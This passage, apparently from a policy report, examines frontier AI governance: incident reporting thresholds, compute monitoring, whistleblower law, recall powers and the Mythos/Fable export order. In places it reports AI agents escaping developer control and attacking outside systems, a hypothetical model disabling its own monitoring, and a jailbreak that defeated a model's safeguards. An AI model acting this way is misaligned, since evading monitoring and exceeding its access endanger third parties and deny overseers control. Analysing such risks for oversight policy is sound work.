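They fault both the EU and California for requiring confirmed harm in most cases, even for dangers that officials need to know about earlier. They quote SB 53's rule on stolen weights as including property damage, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower section. The definition for reporting is even narrower.

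The rules also assess each incident separately. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but each image, assessed alone, might seem only moderately harmful. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to combine related computer failures that have the same root cause. AI developers have no equivalent duty. This gap matters for extreme risks too, because fifty minor escapes through the same kind of weakness may be a better warning than one dramatic escape.

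Some legal thresholds are hard to apply. A developer can't easily tell from its logs whether someone has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". California's thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion are clear, but so high that a breach harming 10,000 users could fall far below them. The rules for financial firms use several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

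The last fault is that reporting rules are written for events with a beginning and an end, although some harms are continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but no single moment would trigger a report. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerance, as banks do for fraud losses. If a regulator set it at 0.1% (an invented figure), a developer would have to report when the share of users reached that level, even if no one had identified a particular incident. Developers would first have to agree on what they are measuring.

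The exercise is better at finding faults than at showing that the proposed criteria work. Ten incidents are a small sample, and the researchers were testing their own framework. That framework covers international escalation, whereas the laws govern reports by developers. On the researchers' severity scale, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the level needed for escalation in any single category of harm. The researchers escalated both after assessing many cases together, which suggests that the decisions depended partly on their judgement. They acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently.

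In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) also found rules that failed to combine related incidents or require reports of near misses. The EU Code goes a little further than the Act. When signatories report a serious incident, they must eventually include any connected patterns they have found, such as data on near misses. But a near miss alone doesn't require an incident report.

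### What a count of incidents can show

More reports don't necessarily mean that AI has become more dangerous. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Schwab and colleagues. That is a rise of 55%. But if people used AI twice as much in 2025, the number of incidents per use would have fallen by about 22%:

(362 ÷ 233) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.78

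(The doubling is only an assumption.) *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) recommends estimating harm and exposure separately for this reason. Exposure is the opportunity for harm, measured for example by the number of conversations or the hours agents work. If exposure and harm per unit of exposure are both rising, governments should respond urgently. If exposure is rising but harm per unit of exposure is falling, existing safeguards may be working.

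The number of recorded incidents can also rise because people look for them more closely. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned agent actions in ten evaluation runs. A laboratory that never looked for such actions would have recorded none. Regulators should therefore be careful about treating the company that reports the most incidents as the most dangerous, especially if they want it to keep reporting.

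### Dangerous capabilities without an incident

Sometimes a developer discovers that a model could do something dangerous before it has done so. Suppose testers find that a new model can reliably break into a type of controller used in water treatment plants. A confidential warning would give the controller's manufacturer time to fix the flaw before anyone outside the AI company could use the model. If the dangerous capability were biological, officials could ask companies that sell DNA to screen certain orders more carefully.

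In findings that AGORA reproduces, California's legislators wrote that prompt incident reports would help the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. Yet discovering such a capability is not one of the four events that trigger a report.

The state might still learn of a discovery through a large developer's quarterly summary on internal use, but a discovery made just after one summary could go unreported until the next. In the EU, the Commission may not receive the developer's report until just before the model goes on the market.

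President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer, requiring developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to share their safety test results with the US government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and his own order of June 2026 relies on companies volunteering.

A new rule could require developers to tell one designated agency within a few days when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. The agency would pass the warning to people who could act on it, such as software makers or health officials. It would have to protect the reports carefully, because a report describing a new way to attack water plants, for example, would help an attacker.

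Defining the threshold would be difficult. If it were vague, cautious companies might report every worrying test result while others reported nothing. Using the thresholds in companies' own safety frameworks would be simple, but a developer could then avoid reporting by setting its thresholds too high. A standard test would be fairer where a good one exists. It would work better for hacking, where testers can check whether an attack succeeded, than for loss of control, which has no agreed measure. Even a good threshold would achieve little if companies responded by testing less, so the duty to report would need to come with a requirement to test.

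### What regulators have received

Very little information about reported incidents is public. California developers submit their reports confidentially through a channel described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES must give the legislature its first annual report on incidents by 1 January 2027. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists that deadline but no completed report. Cal OES will anonymise and combine the information it publishes, so readers may not learn which companies submitted reports.

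At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. A count of zero reports would not show whether companies were complying, since it could mean either that nothing reportable had happened or that companies had failed to report incidents. The reporting duties in New York and Illinois have not yet begun. Mengesha and colleagues note that serious incident reports in the EU go to different authorities, and that nobody has to combine or publish them.

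California has learned more from investigating OpenAI than it has disclosed from its incident reporting system. The attorney general began the investigation after the Hugging Face attack and sued the company on 16 November (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages about selected incidents.

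These are allegations, and "losing control" could cover anything from a brief, harmless escape to a serious attack. But SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report even 80 losses of control if they injured nobody, caused no catastrophe and involved no deception of the kind the law covers. The Carnegie study of SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and others concludes that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state could start by requiring a short confidential report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, even if the intrusion causes no harm.

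## What governments can see of development: registration, computing power and employees' warnings

Officials receive incident reports only after something has gone wrong, and only if the developer sends them. Researchers on extreme risks also wanted governments to know which powerful models companies were building, and to hear from employees who believed their company was taking too much risk.

### Why officials need to know before release

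A government that first hears of a dangerous model at its launch has few options. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add that a model takes far less computing power to run than to train, so officials would struggle to find every computer running a copy, especially if the copy was stolen. They conclude that rules on selling and using models can't prevent the most severe harms unless governments also oversee development. Not all of the paper's 19 authors, who include OpenAI staff and Yoshua Bengio, endorsed every policy in it.

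In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that companies report the model design, computing power, data and training objectives of current and upcoming training runs. Only governments would receive these details, because competitors could profit from them. Information about test results and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts, and other developers that shared information of their own. Separating commercially sensitive information from safety information is hard, since a better way of making a model follow instructions is both a safety measure and a commercial advantage.

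Kolt and colleagues give the EU AI Act as an example of regulators caught off guard. Its early drafts did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Advance notice of a new model would give officials time to prepare tests and find specialists, though they couldn't tell from it how capable the model would be.

### Why computing power is easier to watch

Building a frontier model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry and colleagues think compute is the best of these for governments to monitor, because of four properties:

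- **It is detectable.** A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, usually in a big data centre that draws a lot of electricity.
- **It is excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can cut off its users, but anyone who has an algorithm can copy it. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.
- **It is quantifiable.** Officials can count chips and look up their speed. Nobody can measure a researcher's talent so simply.
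- **Few firms make it.** In 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Some arithmetic shows how visible a run of 10^26 operations is. Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and the developer gets 40% of that in practice. The run then takes:

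10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

That is 100,000 chips running for about 29 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would use roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Renting them at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost about $140 million. A company could hardly hide this, though an outsider who spotted the data centre wouldn't know what the chips were computing.

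"Compute policy" can mean requiring developers to report large training runs, making cloud companies check who rents their chips, or giving researchers chips to use. A law can include the last of these without giving officials any information about what companies are building.

### Reporting large training runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 is the closest the United States has come to monitoring training runs. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers using more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to tell the federal government about the training, who held the model's weights and how it had performed in safety tests. Kolt and colleagues note that the threshold was only 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences.

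The order also required anyone who acquired or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Officials could have compared these reports with those on training runs. If a company owned enough chips to do 10^26 operations in a month but reported no large training run, officials could have asked how it was using the chips.

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from AI developers. That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement on 20 January 2025. The binding duty to report lasted only about a year because it depended on an order that the next president could cancel.

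The order's reporting rule has ended, but CSIS observes that its threshold of 10^26 operations remains the reference point for most state bills. However, California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to announce a training run. New York's register covers only the companies, and the quarterly summaries on internal use may include little about models still in training.

Federal policy in 2026 has relied on companies to volunteer information. A company that stays out of the voluntary scheme in President Trump's June order does not have to disclose that it has an unreleased model.

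The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks once they expect a model to pass 10^25 operations. They must also document a model's design, computing power, training time and energy use, and the AI Office can demand these records. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

The weakness of the EU rule is that it depends on the developer's own estimate of its compute. No cloud company or data centre owner has to confirm the figure, and CSIS reports that EU legislators never considered imposing duties on providers of computing power. If a developer understated its compute, the Commission would probably find out only by requesting records or hearing from an employee.

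California may go further. In September, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told the state's Government Operations Agency to study changes to its AI safety laws, including a requirement that large developers have outside verifiers in their laboratories. The list includes nothing on compute reporting or whistleblowers, although the agency could add to it. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting proposals, which would require independent testing throughout training and more transparency about AI systems that do AI research.

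If legislators adopt these proposals, verifiers could learn about a training run without anyone monitoring chips, but only at companies the state already knew about. Compute reporting is more useful for finding a developer nobody had thought to inspect.

### Checking cloud customers

Most AI developers rent their chips, and in 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Google owned most of the large data centres outside China. Sastry and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out chips follow "know your customer" rules, as banks do. A provider would check who its largest customers are and report very heavy use to a regulator.

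The provider would not have to read anyone's code, because it already counts chip-hours in order to bill for them. Take a customer that rents a million chip-hours on the chips described above. Even at full speed, it could perform at most:

1,000,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 = 3.6 × 10^24 operations

A customer that rents too few chip-hours can't have trained a model above the EU or American threshold on those chips, so the provider has nothing to report. A customer that rents 70 million chip-hours might have trained one, and an official could ask whether it did.

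California's vetoed SB 1047 contained a version of this idea. Before letting a customer use enough computing power to train a model the bill covered, the operator of a large cluster would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly. Operators would have kept records for seven years and given them to the attorney general only on request, rather than reporting automatically as Sastry and colleagues describe.

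Biden's order included checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but that provision ended with the rest of the order. No later state law revived such checks. The California and New York acts put duties only on developers, and the Illinois act adds some for auditors.

Customer checks would also help after an incident. If investigators traced an attack to a particular model, they could ask the company hosting it to shut it down and identify the customer running it, much as the authorities do with websites that sell illegal drugs.

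But the checks have large gaps. A developer that owns its data centre has no cloud provider to check it. One that rents from five providers could stay below the reporting limit at each and go unnoticed unless a regulator added up the totals. The checks would therefore reveal little about the best-known American companies, which officials can already identify, and would be more useful for finding a newcomer or a foreign group working through a front company.

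Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international register of advanced chips, in which manufacturers and sellers would record every transfer. It could help detect developers that own their hardware and smugglers who divert chips. The researchers warn that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse such a register. None of the frontier AI laws creates one.

### Privacy, trade secrets and a weakening signal

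Cloud companies store medical records, private messages and unpublished research, so requiring them to inspect how customers use their chips could be very intrusive. Sastry and colleagues say that naive monitoring might be disastrous for privacy and human rights. They would exempt small users and, where possible, rely on measurements that don't expose customers' data.

A high threshold avoids most of the privacy problem, since no private individual rents $140 million of computing power. It works less well for biology. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^23 operations takes about 69,000 chip-hours, or 100 chips for a month, and costs around $140,000, which a university laboratory could afford. Officials would need information about many ordinary scientists to find every specialised biological model of this size, which makes the privacy objection much stronger.

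Less intrusive methods can reveal something about what chips are doing. A cluster that serves customers needs constant internet traffic, while a cluster that trains a model mostly reads data stored nearby. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of its training generating answers, as it would for customers. Chips could also keep tamper-resistant logs for developers to show inspectors, but in 2024 that still needed research.

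Reporting to government also puts trade secrets at risk. An agency that collected plans from every frontier developer would know more about the industry than any company in it, which would make its files a target for spies. Its employees might also later take jobs with one of the developers, knowing its rivals' plans. Kolt and colleagues therefore list strong information security among the qualities a government recipient needs, along with technical competence, legal authority and independence. In their report for Governor Newsom, Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies can disclose what their competitors already know with little harm to their business, and give more sensitive facts to the government alone, if it can protect them.

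An agency can also ask for less information. To learn that a large training run is about to begin, it needs the developer's name, the location, the dates and the expected number of computing operations, but not the model's design, which a rival would most like to steal.

Efficiency gains are a harder problem, because no safeguard removes them. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every year. (The real rate is uncertain.) A capability that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would take an eighth of that in 2029:

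10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25

A developer could then do the run in a month with 12,500 of the same chips, or with fewer if chips had become faster. Lowering the threshold each year would still catch such runs, but it would also catch a growing number of harmless ones. Monitoring is therefore better at finding the first company to reach a capability than at finding those that follow with less computing power. Finding the first company still gives a government some time to prepare before the capability spreads.

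### CalCompute and computing power for researchers

Few university researchers can afford the chips that AI companies use. A public cluster could let them test models and safety methods without depending on a company's donation. LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* shows that SB 1047 contained a plan for one, called CalCompute, and SB 53 brought it back.

According to the summary in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, SB 53 set up a consortium within the Government Operations Agency to develop a framework for a computing cluster, CalCompute. It did not create the cluster itself. The consortium's report, due by 1 January 2027, must cover existing computing resources in the state, the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, possible sources of money, and rules for governing and using the cluster, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. These provisions take effect only if the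 legislature appropriates money for them.

So far it has not done so. The California State Assembly's *Agenda* (2026) for an April budget subcommittee meeting listed several requests from the Government Operations Agency, but none for CalCompute. The state then left the project out of its budget in May, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). An independent group that had been working with the agency formed a consortium itself, with the agency's approval, and is writing the report. It includes researchers from seven California universities.

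On a Manifund fundraising page, *calcompute framework report research funding*, the group says it is a non-profit, not a government agency, and that it advocates for public computing power and wants to help create it. Its members may well know the subject better than anyone else available, but legislators should remember that the people estimating the project's cost want it to happen. In early December, California's official entry for the report, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed a due date but no filing.

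In November the Government Operations Agency proposed funding the cluster through a surcharge on the fees that AI developers would pay to independent verification organisations. The state plans to certify these organisations to assess AI systems for safety. The agency does not have to publish its application criteria for them until May 2027, so the surcharge could not raise money soon even if legislators approved it quickly.

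A working CalCompute would let researchers examine open-weight models in depth and develop better tests, but they would still need a developer's permission to look inside a closed model. Whether the state should own the hardware is debatable. Sastry and colleagues note that many economists generally prefer giving people money to giving them goods. California could instead offer researchers grants to rent chips. The main argument for public ownership is that it would make researchers independent of the companies they study, which also sell much of the available computing power.

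The federal counterpart is further along. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing power and other tools, began as a pilot in 2024 under Biden's executive order and continued after the order's reporting rules ended. GovExec (2026) reports that supercomputing centres in San Diego and Austin will lead a new operations centre meant to turn the pilot into a lasting national service. The EU gives researchers and start-ups time on public supercomputers through its AI Factories. Governments have found it easier to share computing power than to monitor it, probably because few people object to being given access.

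### Warnings about lawful conduct

Employees can tell officials things that chip counts and company reports would not reveal. But ordinary whistleblower laws protect them mainly when they report that their employer has broken the law, for example through fraud or illegal dumping. Much of the conduct that worries researchers in frontier AI is legal. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. Under these laws, an employee who reported this could be right about the danger and still have no protection, because the company had broken only its own rules.

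In 2024, current and former employees of AI companies made this point in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They also objected to confidentiality agreements that stopped them from speaking. Until that spring, OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned.

SB 53 partly solved the problem by requiring large developers in California to follow their published safety frameworks. An employee who reports a breach of a framework is therefore reporting a violation of the law, and the state's general whistleblower law protects all employees who do that. The general law still does not cover warnings about dangers that no framework mentions, or warnings that a company is following a framework that is too weak.

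### Who may warn, and whom they may tell

The table compares the main protections, including general state laws that also apply to AI companies. The federal bill is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

| Law | Who has protection | For reporting what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate |
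| EU whistleblowing directive | Current, former and prospective staff, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act, or acts that defeat its purpose | The company, authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| New York, general labour law | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies |
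| Illinois, general whistleblower law | Employees | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Supervisors, government agencies |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees, contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Supervisors, regulators, Congress |

Suppose staff at an AI company discover that an unreleased model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. Managers decide to keep using the model, and nothing in the company's safety framework forbids this. In California, SB 53 would protect a safety tester who warned the attorney general if she had reasonable cause to believe that the danger met the law's definition of catastrophic. It would probably not protect an engineer who noticed the same thing while maintaining the company's servers, because managing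 such risks isn't his job. It would not protect a contractor.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) mainly criticizes this narrow coverage, which it traces to late amendments. SB 1047 was broader and, according to CSIS, counted some contractors and subcontractors as employees. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that wider coverage burdens companies, which may need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements for people they do not employ.

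SB 53 gives real protection to the people it covers, so "illusion" is too strong a word in their case. A large developer must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and send them monthly updates on its response. If one of them sues and shows that a warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway. Still, the safety team may be small, and managers who want to avoid trouble can withhold worrying facts from it.

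SB 53's list of recipients for employees' warnings also leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that collects reports of critical safety incidents. An employee who first reported a danger to that office might not have the act's protection if the danger involved no breach of the law.

New York legislators removed the whistleblower section from the RAISE Act, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity. But Section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger, whether or not anyone has broken the law, so the server engineer would have a better claim in New York than in California. Illinois has a similar general rule, and its frontier AI act also protects certain employees. A whistleblower section in the RAISE Act could still have required companies to tell staff about their rights, as California's does.

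But these laws mostly protect people who work in the state that passed them. Many leading AI companies have their headquarters and much of their staff in California, so that state's narrow definition matters more than New York's broad one.

The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblowing directive to people who report infringements of the Act, with protection from August 2026. The directive covers far more people than SB 53. They must usually report to the company or an authority before going public, but can go public directly if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. The directive does not protect warnings about every danger that is lawful, but it would protect a warning about conduct that defeats the purpose of the AI Act.

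The Code of Practice adds examples of what CSIS calls a "healthy risk culture", including that a company should not retaliate against staff who tell the authorities about systemic risks. The AI Office has also run a confidential reporting tool since November 2025. An employee in San Francisco could use it, but European employment law would probably not protect her if the company then fired her.

The federal bill would give that employee the most protection. It covers reports of failures to respond to danger as well as breaches of law, and it also protects contractors. Workers could seek reinstatement and double their lost pay, and a company could not make them sign these rights away. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

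Wider protection will produce some mistaken warnings, and a few employees may disclose secrets that help a competitor or an attacker. Bommasani and colleagues would reduce that risk by giving employees clear, secure channels to a named authority. Such a channel is useful only if the official who receives the warning understands it. For example, a report that a model "switched off its monitoring" could describe a serious loss of control or a routine software fault, and someone in the attorney general's office would have to work out which.

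## Powers to stop a model, security duties, penalties and liability

Officials need legal powers to act on an employee's warning, even if they believe it. Bengio and colleagues asked governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, halt their development or use, and require security that could withstand hackers working for a state. They wanted these restrictions to last only "until adequate protections are ready".

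### Four ways to stop a model

People use "kill switch" to mean several different things. Take Heron, the imaginary model that beats specialists at diagnosing failed virology experiments.

If the law required a licence for development, the company would need permission before it trained Heron. Refusing the licence would also protect the public from theft of the model and misuse inside the company, because Heron would not exist. But officials would have to decide before anyone could test Heron, so they could judge only the company's plans, security and earlier models.

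A bar on release would come later, when officials could see test results. It would keep Heron from customers, though the company could still use it internally. A recall power would apply after release, perhaps because testers had missed a way around the safeguards that customers then found. Recall works well when a model runs on the developer's own computers, but badly once people have downloaded it.

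A shutdown capability is a developer's own technical means of stopping every copy of a model that it controls. A developer without one might be unable to obey a recall order quickly.

| Measure | EU | California, New York and Illinois | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before development | No | No | No |
| Official approval before release | No | No | No |
| Power to recall or withdraw a model | Yes, since August 2026 | No | No specific power, but officials used export controls in June 2026 |
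| Duty to be able to shut a general-purpose model down | No | No | No |

OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, as CSIS recalls, but none of these governments has introduced it.

### The European Commission's recall power

The European Commission's *Article 93* (official text with amendments up to July 2026) lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask for safeguards if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. These requests are in effect binding, because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The power became enforceable on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began.

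Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three escalating powers. The AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate the model, and then request that the provider change or withdraw it. Before making that request, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

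The European Commission has said it prefers to begin with less formal "technical compliance dialogues", and that these would continue after August. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm alert, describes a request to withdraw a model as a step for serious cases. Starting with dialogue is sensible when a company has written a poor risk assessment. It would be too slow if a model were already helping people attack hospitals, but the structured dialogue is optional, so the Commission could skip it.

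Christoph compares the new powers with those in the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law's duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Even so, companies took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking for information.

The recall power has gaps. A developer does not need approval before releasing a model, and it is debatable whether the Commission could "restrict" one that is not yet on the market. A developer that withdrew its model from Europe could still sell it elsewhere.

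### What the American states left out

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was a substantive limit on release, although developers would have made the first judgment about the risk themselves and would not have needed an official's approval. The amended act, which is modelled on California's, omits the ban. California and Illinois never enacted an equivalent.

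A state can still penalise a developer for breaking a promise in its safety framework, such as one not to release Heron before outsiders had tested it. But the frontier AI acts give no official the power to take Heron off the market. An attorney general may be able to get a court order under older laws, though a lawsuit is a slow way to deal with an emergency. California's attorney general asked for an injunction when he sued OpenAI in November.

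According to CSIS, the shutdown requirement in SB 1047 was one of the bill's most controversial provisions and went well beyond anything legislators considered in negotiating the EU AI Act. The requirement also covered copies and modified versions of a model.

Such a duty would save time in an emergency, because a developer that had lost control of a model would already have a rehearsed way to stop it. But a developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so a strict version of the duty would amount to a ban on open-weight models. A sudden shutdown can also do harm if customers depend on the model for important work. A narrower duty, covering only copies under the developer's control and requiring a plan for affected customers, would avoid most of these problems. The leading companies can probably meet it already, since Anthropic took two models offline within hours in June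 2026.

### The order against Mythos and Fable

Anthropic did this because the US Commerce Department sent it a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a more limited version of Mythos that Anthropic had released widely that week. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

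ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced models. The step came ten days after President Trump signed an order making pre-release testing voluntary.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak that got around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, which gives Anthropic's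 account some outside support. The government did not publish the evidence others would need to assess the threat.

#### A law for exports

Export control law exists mainly to keep goods and technology from foreign adversaries. The letter relied on two parts of that law, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Officials can impose such a requirement on a single company by letter, without first consulting the public.

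Neither ground fits a worldwide order well. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries. It is also unclear whether a company "exports" a model when the model answers a foreigner's question, because the user receives text while the weights stay on the company's servers. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way was not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the law did not already cover it.

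The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could use its access to distil the model and so obtain much of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because potential access to a technology is not enough under the department's rules. The rules also exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the relevant part of the law, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

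Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the order a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to settle the question.

#### How the order ended

On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable was due to return worldwide the next day, according to the German broadcaster DW.

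In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The government's testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". But the department reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. It did not say what change in circumstances would justify doing so, and Spencer Fane notes that the letter does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

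The order may have affected other companies too. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request. OpenAI may not have regarded the request as voluntary, because a rival had just lost its best products for refusing one.

#### Whether this was a good way to stop a model

The episode is the clearest evidence so far that a government can stop a commercial frontier model within hours. That speed is valuable to anyone worried about extreme risks. If the jailbreak had really given the public access to Mythos's full hacking abilities, waiting several months for a hearing would have been reckless.

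However, export law restricts a technology based on who receives it, which is a poor measure of how dangerous the technology is. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept selling Fable to Americans, including criminals. The order also would not have addressed a model that escaped its developer's control inside the United States. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) adds that excluding foreign staff could have removed some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

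There was also reason to doubt that officials were being consistent. They reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and the government was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of its products. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says the order imposed the mandatory preclearance that Trump's own earlier order had ruled out, with less process than the voluntary scheme.

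Rozenshtein, a law professor, wants Congress to pass a law that sets standards and a procedure. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases if the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Officials could still act as quickly as they did with the June order if the law let them suspend a model for, say, 14 days, after which they would have to show their evidence to a judge or lift the suspension. The law would still need a standard for deciding which jailbreaks are serious enough to justify stopping a model. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases, since no developer can yet prevent them.

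### Security duties

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without safeguards, and a recall or shutdown would not affect the copy. States are the hardest thieves to stop, because they have more money, patience and skill than ordinary criminals and can recruit or threaten employees.

The EU AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for systemic-risk models, but doesn't specify which attackers a developer must be able to resist. The Code of Practice, by Samwald and colleagues, is more specific and requires signatories to set a security goal that covers insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers they expect. Each company judges for itself whether to expect a foreign intelligence service to target it, and should prepare for one if it does. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document for companies following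 the Code, includes encrypting the weights, limiting which employees can access them and guarding against insiders.

The Code exempts models that are less capable than one already available to download. This is reasonable, because a thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

California's SB 53 requires less. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a large developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by outsiders or insiders. The law sets no minimum standard of security, so a company could comply by accurately describing mediocre security and maintaining it. New York and Illinois take the same approach.

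CSIS found security measures in every text it compared except a framework that Anthropic had proposed for legislators, and it called that omission surprising. So there is wide agreement that developers should protect their models, but none of the enacted laws expressly requires protection against attacks by a nation-state.

The best objection to requiring private companies to withstand a determined intelligence service is that they may be unable to. Doing so could mean isolating computers from the internet, vetting staff and restricting what researchers can do, all of which slow the work. Companies would also need warnings that only their own government's intelligence agencies can provide. These are good reasons to phase the duty in and to give companies official help. Bengio and colleagues proposed the duty only for exceptionally capable systems.

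In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents started inside OpenAI's own network and got out. So a developer of models that can hack now has to secure its computers against the models as well as against thieves.

### What a breach can cost

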